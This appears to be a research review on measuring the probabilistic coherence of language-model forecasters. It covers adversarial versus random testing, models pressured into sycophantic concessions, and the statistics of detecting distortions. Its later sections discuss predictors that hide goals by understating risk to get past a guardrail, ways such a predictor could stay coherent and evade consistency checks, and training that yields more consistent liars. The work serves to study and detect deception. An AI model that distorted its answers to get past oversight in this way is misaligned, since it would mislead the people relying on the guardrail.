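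Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for consistency across related questions. They warn that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also cite experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

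### Searches that do worse than random

The genetic algorithm optimised the same kind of difference that the tester wanted to find. A search that optimises something else can do worse than drawing queries at random. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) showed this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, using 24 small models trained on the move lists of chess games. They tested whether the models always chose legal moves. This isn't a test of coherence, but legality, like coherence, is defined by an exact rule.

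Balogh and Jelasity compared a random opponent with three that chose their moves by different rules. Each opponent played legal moves as White and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. The table shows how often each succeeded against a model trained on ten million random games with the usual objective of predicting the next move.

| How the opponent chose its move | Success rate |
|---|---|
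| At random | 67.3% |
| To maximise the probability of an illegal reply | 97.2% |
| To maximise errors in a probe that reads the board from the model's internal activity | 54.1% |
| To play the move the model considered least likely | 51.6% |

Against all 12 models trained on random games, the opponent that maximised the probability of an illegal reply caused more failures than the random opponent, and the one that used the probe caused fewer. The opponent that played unlikely moves caused more failures than the random one against five of the 12. Balogh and Jelasity found that the board position read by the probe has no causal role in most of the models' moves, so a move that makes the probe misread the board won't necessarily make the model play illegally.

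### Language models that write the questions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small language model, the questioner, to make other models contradict themselves. In one task, the questioner plays a user who wrongly objects to a target model's correct answer, and it succeeds if the target says it made a mistake. Reinforcement learning rewards successful objections, making the questioner more likely to produce similar ones. The table compares the trained questioner with the same model before training and with fixed tests from an existing benchmark.

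| Target model | Fixed tests | Untrained questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6% | 2.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 1.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 1.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 1.4% | 18.3% |

The trained questioner did much better, but Huang and colleagues measured its success on the same 73 starting questions they had trained it on. It also settled on one kind of objection for each target. With Qwen3 8B, it always quoted an answer back and insisted that the answer was wrong, so the 51.6% success rate measures how well that one objection works.

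In a second task, which had only 20 cases, the target had to remember a preference the user had mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. Fixed tests exposed failures in 35% to 40% of cases for the three smallest targets, while trained questioners exposed failures in 15% to 25%. Trained questioners did better against the two largest targets.

A predictor that gives in to a false objection has a fault, but it isn't necessarily incoherent. A coherent predictor may lower its probability for a statement after someone disputes it, because the objection is new evidence. To test coherence, the tester would have to ask related questions in separate sessions, without arguing.

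In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) question a model about its own explanations. Their program extracts simple statements from an explanation, combines them according to fixed patterns, and has a language model turn them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. The questioned model contradicts its explanation if its reply differs from the expected answer. In the baseline, a language model wrote the questions and expected answers without the extraction step.

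People rated both sets of questions for 20 explanations. They judged 45.0% of Cross-Examiner's questions and 38.3% of the baseline's to be fully valid, meaning that the question could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. But Cross-Examiner produced fewer valid questions (18, compared with the baseline's 23) because its best version attempted two questions per explanation, while the best baseline attempted three.

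Cross-Examiner's advantage was that it produced fewer bad questions. In 12 of its 40 attempts it produced no question, a failure that a program can detect. Of the 28 questions it did produce, 36% weren't fully valid, compared with 59% of the baseline's 56. Villa and colleagues chose the best of several versions of each method using these same 20 explanations, so both methods may do worse on new ones. They rated the questions but didn't count the contradictions either method found.

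Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) used longer interrogations in *PICon* to test persona agents, which are language models that play a particular person. In sessions of 50 questions, GPT-5 asked follow-ups based on the agent's earlier answers. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. The contradiction appears only when all three statements are combined.

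### False contradictions

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 63 real people in the same way. The judge, another language model, marked about 6% of their answers as contradicting earlier ones. Some of these were probably real contradictions, so the judge wrongly marked at most about 6% of people's answers.

The corresponding figure was 25% for agents from Character.ai and 46% for OpenCharacter. Five of the eight groups of agents had lower rates than people, between 2% and 4%, but these groups also avoided more questions. One of them, Consistent LLM, gave a substantive answer only 20% of the time, compared with 86% for people. A low contradiction rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions the model answered.

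In Huang and colleagues' memory task, people reviewed 201 of the automated judge's decisions. About 6% of the failures the judge reported were false (a precision of 94%), and it missed 17% of the real failures.

These figures don't apply to a more coherent predictor. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of consistent answers and catches every real contradiction. If 25% of answers are contradictory, about 8% of its reports will be false, but if only 1% are contradictory, about 75% will be false. As predictors become more coherent, testers therefore need more accurate judges or a person to check each reported contradiction.

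Search can make false contradictions more common, because an optimiser rewarded for reported contradictions will learn to produce them whether or not they are real. For example, it may favour "paraphrases" that slightly change a deadline. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by using a stronger judge for the final evaluation than for training. Chess symmetries avoid it because a program can verify them exactly.

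A check based on valid logic can still give a false alarm if a prediction affects its own outcome. Fluri and colleagues note that several different predictions may each come true if someone announces that one, and that their checks don't account for this.

### Equal query budgets

A search usually uses many more queries than the method it is compared with, which makes the two hard to compare. *JevAdvBench* (2026) illustrates this with attacks that change the questions given to decision-making models, from spelling changes to added arguments and commands. A single proposed change flipped 13.1% of decisions, while a full search flipped 43.2%. Attacks that finished within 24 queries already accounted for 29.0%.

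The paper attributes the gain to the combination of a larger budget, the choice among candidates and feedback from the model. To measure the value of feedback, a tester would have to compare the search with the same number of independent proposals. If each proposal had a separate 13.1% chance of flipping a decision, 24 proposals would flip 97% of decisions. The real figure would be lower, because almost no change flips the decision on some questions. Even so, a comparison with one proposal can't show that feedback helped.

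| Study | What the methods shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, chess | 50,000 boards each | Search used one symmetry, and random drawing may have used seven |
| Fluri and colleagues, legal verdicts | One reworded fact per case | Targeted rewording needed access to the model's internals |
| Balogh and Jelasity | The rules of the game | The best opponent ran the model on every legal move before choosing |
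| Huang and colleagues | The starting questions | Training the questioner took a few thousand queries |
| *JevAdvBench* | The questions and the review of proposals | One proposal against a search with many queries |
| Villa and colleagues | 20 explanations | Two questions per explanation against three |

Only the two comparisons by Fluri and colleagues gave both methods roughly equal budgets, and neither involved forecasts from a language model. It is still unknown how much adversarial search improves on random checks for finding incoherent forecasts on an equal budget.

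Whether a questioner is worth training depends on how many contradictions the tester needs. Suppose training takes 5,000 queries. Against Qwen3 8B, the untrained questioner of Huang and colleagues would need about 37 attempts per contradiction, and the trained one about two. Training would then save queries only if the tester wants more than about 140 contradictions, so the untrained questioner is the better choice for finding a single counterexample.

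A tester can also search first and then sample at random. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* to check whether further training has made a model less reliable on a given question. Their auditor first searches a set of paraphrases for one on which the model has become worse. If it finds none, it independently draws new paraphrases, using a separate budget, and calculates a statistical bound from these alone. If they all pass, the auditor gets the usual bound for a random sample with no failures, which applies only to the distribution the paraphrases came from.

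## How incoherent current language models are

Suppose a predictor deliberately understates the risk of a product recall. It gives 0.10 to a recall and 0.85 to no recall, which add up to 0.95. This proves that the predictor is incoherent, but if other predictors often make errors of that size by accident, it is little evidence that the distortion was deliberate. When a distortion is smaller than the ordinary level of incoherence, no single check can distinguish it from error. At best, the tester may notice that there are too many violations, but only if they know how many to expect.

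### Fifteen models and the next day's stock returns

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar reported measurements for 15 language models. They drew 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, such as a return within a certain range. Each question went to a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The study collected 365,100 answers. About 95% of them came from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights that was used for the follow-up experiments.

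The linear program finds the guaranteed profit for each set of answers, and the mean ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. All 15 models were about equally accurate, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would have a Brier score of 0.25 and allow a guaranteed profit of 0.25, so Mistral's answers were nearly as incoherent as that predictor's.

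Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the less coherent models also tended to be less accurate.

Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can explain at most 0.00005. This model dates from August 2025, and the others included newer, more capable ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee greater coherence, at least at the default reasoning settings used here.

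### Choosing the events is choosing the test

The figure of 0.002 describes GPT-OSS-120B only on those 14 events, because adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. A tester could get a profit of zero from any model by choosing logically unrelated events, since any probabilities for them are coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar showed how much this matters by asking about two stocks together. They added 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls in this range and stock B in that one", whose probabilities must add up to those for each stock alone. These raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original test. Questions that combined several days also raised the profit.

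Some of this rise could come from asking more questions. To rule that out, they compared sets of eight events each. In some sets, two or more joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the others, the joint events were spread out so that no such requirement applied. The sets with the requirement allowed more profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

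The text surrounding a question can affect the profit even more than the events do. In one experiment, each question included a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes raised the profit significantly, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and irrelevant details could raise it about tenfold. The two worst notes expressed optimism about the stock and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a note raises the model's probabilities for both an event and its complement, they will add up to more than 1. A model might reasonably treat the requester's optimism as evidence about the stock, but its probabilities should still be coherent.

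Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but giving it a forecasting procedure, the company's name or a news headline raised it. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error.

These follow-up experiments covered one subject and used one model, chosen because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no standard way of measuring consistency in the studies they surveyed. A tester therefore can't take a baseline from the literature and has to measure one with the same kind of questions and the same format as the real test.

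### Reasoning about facts the model must infer

Potash tested seven models from late 2026 on questions that depend on an unstated fact. In one, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also estimates the probability that one of the papers is careful, and the probability of closure if that paper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

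0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by an average of 1.9. All seven models did well on simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. They were also nearly exact on most problems that stated every number.

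The gaps were much larger when the evidence came in words such as "usually" and the question combined several linked claims. In those cases, the average gap in log-odds was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 15 and 19 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent, whether Potash compared different models or different wordings of one question.

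*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that earlier models deviated from the probability rules in systematic, human-like ways. Potash found little systematic bias of this kind. Most of the persistent error varied from question to question, and the small overall biases differed in direction between models. This makes a distortion easier to hide, because a tester could subtract a constant bias, but a distortion on one topic is hard to distinguish from errors that already vary by question.

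### Ten checks on real events

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions. For each of ten rules, they built 200 sets from questions on forecasting platforms and 300 from news articles. Their main measure is the arbitrage profit under logarithmic prices, and a model fails a check if the profit reaches 0.01. They used a second measure to test whether the answers are further apart than sampling error would explain if the forecaster were estimating each probability from a limited number of simulated worlds.

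The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check on the arbitrage measure. It also shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Failed, platform questions | Failed, news questions | Correlation, platform | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
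| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
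| The same for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Splitting P(A) by cases | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. They arise partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with Brier scores almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Unlike negation, the conditional rules did better than the test on both sets of questions, so they may be useful for comparing forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

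### Correcting the forecasts

The arbitrage calculation also produces a coherent set of prices, which Paleka and colleagues tried using as improved forecasts. Their program takes a question, generates related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini about all of them and returns the coherent price for the original question. One round doesn't guarantee coherence. If a question gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of that 0.7, the first two answers become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more coherent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably improve coherence on other rules or accuracy.

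Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by using the reasoning behind each forecast. A version of GPT-5.1 with web search forecasts a group of related questions, then a smaller model reads all the forecasts and their reasoning and revises each probability. They trained the smaller model to be accurate and to obey the rules for negations, sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur, and events where one implies another. The table shows the changes from the original forecasts on 1,587 test questions and their related questions.

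| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums to 1 | Violations of monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Replacement by a consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The experiment measured coherence on the same kinds of rules that training rewarded, so it doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other rules.

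Training on accuracy alone can also make a model more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's arbitrage violations by 15% on the checks of Paleka and colleagues. Violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule increased. Andrews notes that the training didn't target consistency.

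A distortion is easier to detect when ordinary incoherence is low. However, a program that reconciles answers before the tester sees them can remove the contradictions a distortion causes along with the accidental ones, so the tester should also ask for the original answers.

### Must next-word predictors be open to Dutch books?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that scaling up language models will never make them coherent. When asked how likely an event is, a language model outputs the number most likely to follow the question, or draws one at random, instead of weighing up the possible numbers.

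Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model gives some weight to each of three hypotheses about their probabilities:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, and so is their weighted average. But a model that outputs the most likely answer will give 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 both give that number. With bets that pay $100, it will buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30, so it will lose $40 whatever happens. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question.

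The argument assumes that the word probabilities respect meaning, so that "yes" to "Is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?", and that the model is uncertain which number to output. Dropping the first assumption doesn't necessarily make models coherent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts Dutch books because models assign probabilities to strings of words, so logically equivalent sentences can get different probabilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to describing models only as next-word predictors, but Goldstein's argument requires only that they choose their words from a probability distribution.

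Goldstein accepts that the argument doesn't apply within one conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers of 30% and 40% can then answer 70%. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) with three models and 30 sets of forecasting questions. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, for almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

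The best reply also applies to separate conversations. A model could work out the weighted average before answering, and then give almost all its probability to "21%". Goldstein grants that this is conceivable but thinks training makes it less likely, because the training text contains varied estimates and training penalises extreme predictions. But models now reason before they answer, and developers train them on the quality of their answers as well as on predicting text. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the same answer every time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, so it had little of the uncertainty that the argument depends on.

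A tester can also avoid the choice of a number. Yuan and colleagues use the probability their trained model gives to "yes", relative to "no", as the forecast. If word probabilities respect meaning, as Goldstein assumes, forecasts obtained this way are coherent. The argument therefore identifies one way next-word prediction can cause incoherence, but doesn't prove that it must.

### Separating a distortion from ordinary error

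Suppose undistorted predictors violate 5% of randomly drawn checks, and a distortion raises this to 6%. The tester wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the distortion (80% power). With p₀ for the baseline rate and p₁ for the distorted one, the number of checks needed is about

m = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 95% and 80%. This gives about 3,100 checks. The tester should expect 156 violations from an undistorted predictor and 187 from the distorted one, and can raise the alarm at 177.

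| Baseline rate | Rate with distortion | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 3,100 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 296,000 |
| 50% | 51% | 15,500 |

If one distortion adds a tenth as many violations as another, it takes almost 100 times as many checks to detect. A high baseline violation rate also makes detection harder, and o1-mini's violation rates for several rules were around 50%.

These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from an undistorted predictor, the first case takes about 6,400 checks of each predictor. Both predictors must also be given the same kinds of questions in the same format, because the distortion in this example raises the violation rate by only a fifth, and a change of prompt could easily have a larger effect.

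Testers can need far fewer checks if they run the same ones on both predictors. Suppose the tester has an earlier version of the model that gives the same answers except where the distortion adds a violation. Then about 670 checks have an 80% chance of turning up at least five new violations. Five differences would all be new violations by chance only one time in 32.

Now consider a rule that looks only at the largest violation in the sample. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester sets a threshold that an undistorted predictor exceeds in only 5% of tests. If the distortion adds violations of ordinary sizes, the sample contains 1.2 times as many violations that might exceed the threshold, so the chance of an alarm is

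1 − 0.95^1.2 ≈ 6%.

This rule almost never detects the distortion, and more checks don't help, because the tester has to raise the threshold as the sample grows. Counting violations detects the same distortion 80% of the time with 3,100 checks.

The largest violation is more useful if the distortion causes unusually large contradictions. Suppose ordinary errors exceed some threshold once in 3,200 checks, while every violation added by the distortion exceeds it. The tester then needs only 161 checks for an 80% chance of detection, with a false alarm risk of about 5%.

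An adversarial search also looks for the largest violations, so its results need a baseline too. The tester can get one by running the same search, with the same query budget, on predictors believed to be undistorted. This shows how large a contradiction the search can find when ordinary error is the only cause.

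## Inferring hidden goals from incoherence

If a predictor has more violations than ordinary error explains, something has distorted its answers, but the count doesn't show what. Safety researchers worry most about distortions that serve a goal. In Scientist AI, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. A predictor that understated this risk for certain harmful answers could get them released. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

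### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. The increase is calculated with the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a stated prior and the training data. Training pushes the predictor towards the same posterior. The argument has three steps:

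1. Serious harm requires many coordinated underestimates of risk. One false "safe" rarely causes a catastrophe, so the predictor has to underestimate risk repeatedly, across many questions or users, in a way that supports a single plan.
2. Such patterns are rare at every level of training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. Here it measures how far the predictor is from the posterior. Among predictors with similar loss, nearly all make errors that don't add up to a plan.
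3. Training gives no signal that selects for these patterns. It rewards a predictor for matching the posterior on a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after anyone uses its answers.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares this to the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, making 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

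That number is so tiny almost entirely because the calculation assumes errors are independent, which the paper's theorem doesn't assume. A neural network uses the same internal machinery for many questions, so its errors are likely to be related. If one predictor in a million has learned to treat gradual emotional influence as harmless, that predictor may make all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous predictors would then be about one in a million.

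### The bound

Bengio and colleagues divide predictors into narrow bands with similar loss and prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of predictors in any loss band that are dangerous before training, when their weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

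Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most R_shell before training, and during training it is at most C_bad times its value before training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if a finite C_bad exists | Proved |
| A finite C_bad exists | Assumed |
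| C_bad is small, because training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors | Argued informally |
| R_shell is small for realistic kinds of harm | Argued informally |
| The guardrail would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly | Assumed |

An appendix derives a more detailed bound, in which the share of dangerous predictors falls exponentially with the number of ways that predictors in a band can differ. The bound may fail if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss, such as changes to its answers to questions that rarely appear in training. The design requires safety questions to have a minimum share of the weight in training, which should help.

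Nobody can currently calculate either factor. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where training ends up. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, but they report no experiments. Finding many such predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

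The assumption about the guardrail also needs support, because many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added together, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The argument leaves out harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse an honest predictor.

The bound limits how often training produces a dangerous predictor, but not how often a test would miss one, so testing can add separate evidence. Suppose the probability of a dangerous predictor is 1 in 10,000 and harmless predictors always pass the test. A pass lowers that probability to 1 in 100,000 if the test catches 90% of dangerous predictors, but only to about 1 in 11,000 if it catches 10%.

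### Where a distortion shows

A consistency check passes if a distortion changes none of the answers it compares, or if the changes cancel out in the rule being tested. A distortion therefore causes violations only in checks that include both altered and unaltered answers.

Suppose an honest predictor gives a product recall a probability of 0.40, and a distorted one lowers this to 0.20. We include a related event, a lawsuit, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column shows one way to make the lower figure coherent.

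| Outcome | Honest probability | Coherent distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and lawsuit | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Recall, no lawsuit | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Lawsuit, no recall | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These outcomes combine into 16 events, including the impossible event and the certain event. Each of the 25 additivity checks compares two possible, mutually exclusive events with their union. If the predictor changes only its answer for a recall, four checks fail, each by 0.2.

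The distortion in the table removes every violation by moving 0.2 of probability from "recall and lawsuit" to "lawsuit, no recall". This changes the answers for the eight events that include exactly one of those two outcomes, so seven linked answers must change along with the original one. The next table shows what happens if the predictor makes only some of these changes.

| Answers changed | Checks that fail, out of 25 |
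|---|---|
| Recall | 4 |
| Recall and its negation | 6 |
| Also "recall and lawsuit" and its negation | 9 |
| Also "lawsuit, no recall" and its negation | 6 |
| All eight | 0 |

So covering up a distortion can make it easier to detect at first. The number of violations falls only once most of the linked answers agree with the new figure.

Any coherent distortion must change at least half of the 16 answers. It changes the probability of at least one outcome, and each event that excludes that outcome forms a pair with the same event plus the outcome. The two answers in a pair differ by the outcome's probability, so at least one of them must change. By the same argument, a coherent distortion with 30 outcomes must change at least 537 million of about a billion answers.

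### Checks on safety-critical questions

If a distortion serves a goal, it should appear where it advances that goal. In Scientist AI, a harmful answer has to get past the guardrail, so the guardrail's questions are an obvious place to look for distortions.

Suppose a tester has 10,000 groups of questions like the one about the recall, each with 25 checks. Only 100 of the groups concern safety. The predictor has changed one answer in each of 20 safety groups, and each change breaks four checks. The table compares drawing checks uniformly from all the groups with drawing them only from the safety groups.

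| | All groups | Safety groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks broken by the distortion | 0.032% | 3.2% |
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding a violation, without ordinary errors | 9,360 | 93 |
| Checks to detect the distortion if ordinary errors break 5% of checks | 3.2 million | 370 |

The figures in the last row are for a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Concentrating the checks makes the distortion 100 times as common in the sample. The tester therefore needs about 100 times fewer checks if there are no ordinary errors, and about 8,500 times fewer if there are, because the number of checks then depends on the square of the difference between the two violation rates.

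The tester may misjudge which answers a predictor with a hidden goal would benefit from distorting. Bengio mentions a predictor that biases its answers so that engineers give it more computing power. It might bias forecasts of chip demand, which few people would call a safety question. The tester can guard against this, as against a red-team model's habits, by drawing half the checks from all the groups. This only doubles the number of checks needed to test the safety groups.

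Safety checks are more useful when they link a safety question to one where the predictor has nothing to gain, or to one whose answer the tester knows. These checks are harder to pass than the negation check, which the predictor can pass by changing two answers together. All of this assumes that the predictor is stateless and doesn't recognise the test.

### Coherent but false world models

The most serious objection to inferring honesty from coherence is that a predictor can mislead people without contradicting itself. If it answers every question from a single false probability distribution, it passes all consistency checks, however many answers they combine. In the recall example, drawing checks only from the safety groups wouldn't help if the predictor changed all eight answers consistently.

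*AI Deception* (2023) makes the same point about consistency checks in general, and warns that training a system against them could make it a more competent and consistent liar. Selection can have a similar effect. If a developer discards every predictor that fails the checks, any misleading ones that remain have passed them all, so running the same checks again won't expose them.

One reply is to anchor the answers to known facts. Suppose records show that 62.5% of recalls lead to a lawsuit, that one in six similar products without a recall faces one, and that the overall probability of a lawsuit is 0.35. If p is the probability of a recall, splitting by cases gives

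0.35 = 0.625p + (1/6)(1 − p),

so p must be 0.40. The coherent distortion above conflicts with these records, because it implies that only 25% of recalls lead to a lawsuit.

But if the tester doesn't know the overall probability of a lawsuit, the predictor can agree with the other two facts and still answer 0.20 for a recall and 0.26 for a lawsuit. Known facts rule out a false answer only when together they restrict the true answer. Anchoring is therefore least useful for the questions on which people most need a predictor.

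Bengio and colleagues also rely on anchoring to fix what statements mean. Their training data separates established facts from people's claims. To explain why people made a claim, the predictor must account for whether the claim is true. Its interpretation of the claim must also fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and other people's claims. A hidden, false interpretation should explain this evidence less well or require a more complicated model. Bengio accepts that he can't completely rule out a drift in meaning and suggests testing for it separately.

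Another reply is to require coherent explanations. In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor gives each a probability. Training penalises the predictor when these probabilities contradict its answer. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.5 that a product has a defect and 0.8 that a defect leads to a recall, the probability of a recall must be at least 0.40, so an answer of 0.20 contradicts the explanation.

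A predictor with a false world model could say instead that only a quarter of the products have the defect. This explanation also supports 0.20, but it gives the tester something to check, and inspecting a sample of products may be easier than forecasting a recall. Explanations are less useful when nobody can verify their steps, or when an obfuscated argument hides a false step. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of a network's internal beliefs may not be expressible in words, so they don't claim to have fully solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of making a model's answers reflect what it knows internally.

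If the predictor has to adjust each answer separately, a distortion plausibly becomes harder to maintain as the number of answers grows. But if it derives all its answers from one distribution, changing two probabilities in the recall example changes all eight answers automatically. We therefore can't judge how difficult a distortion is to maintain from the number of answers it alters.

An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), gives two other reasons to expect a hidden agenda to put a predictor at a disadvantage. The design's prior favours short theories, so adding 10 bits of hidden instructions makes a theory 1,024 times less likely. Any computation used for a hidden plan also isn't available for making predictions. According to the paper, an elaborate agenda would probably need far more than 10 bits, but the problem needs more research. The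 prior's penalty applies to theories in the posterior, but a trained network only approximates the posterior, and a distortion in the network needn't correspond to any of those theories.

The direct training penalty may be small too. Under the common logarithmic loss, answering 0.20 instead of 0.40 raises the loss by about 0.105 on average. If the distorted questions make up one in a million training questions, the overall loss rises by only about 0.0000001.

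Neither paper measures how hard it is to keep a distortion coherent. Researchers could train predictors to understate one risk without contradicting themselves, and record how accuracy and training time change with the number of linked questions. If accuracy hardly falls and training time hardly rises, adding more consistency checks will do little to prevent coherent distortions.

### What a violation says about goals

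Current models often contradict themselves by accident, so a violation doesn't show that a predictor has a goal. Suppose 1 predictor in 10,000 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous predictors but also 5% of harmless ones. A flagged predictor then has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous.

A pattern in the errors is stronger evidence of a hidden goal. If 20 independent errors were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all 20 understate risk would be about one in a million. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation for such a pattern, but the pattern could still come from training data written by companies that play down their products' risks.

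*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) finds the same difficulty in experiments on deception. Even if researchers show that an objective inside a model causes deceptive answers, that objective may have come from the model's training or instructions. According to the paper, no known experiment establishes from deceptive behaviour that the objective is the model's own. Someone deciding whether to use a guardrail may not need to settle this, since a predictor that systematically understates harm is unsafe whatever the cause.

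A more direct test for a goal would change the consequences of an answer while leaving the evidence the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes asking the predictor to assume that its output will be deleted immediately. If the question is about a past event, this assumption shouldn't affect the answer. A different answer would suggest that the predictor's answers depend on their consequences, although the extra wording could also have caused the difference. A predictor that didn't believe the assumption might give the same distorted answer with or without it.

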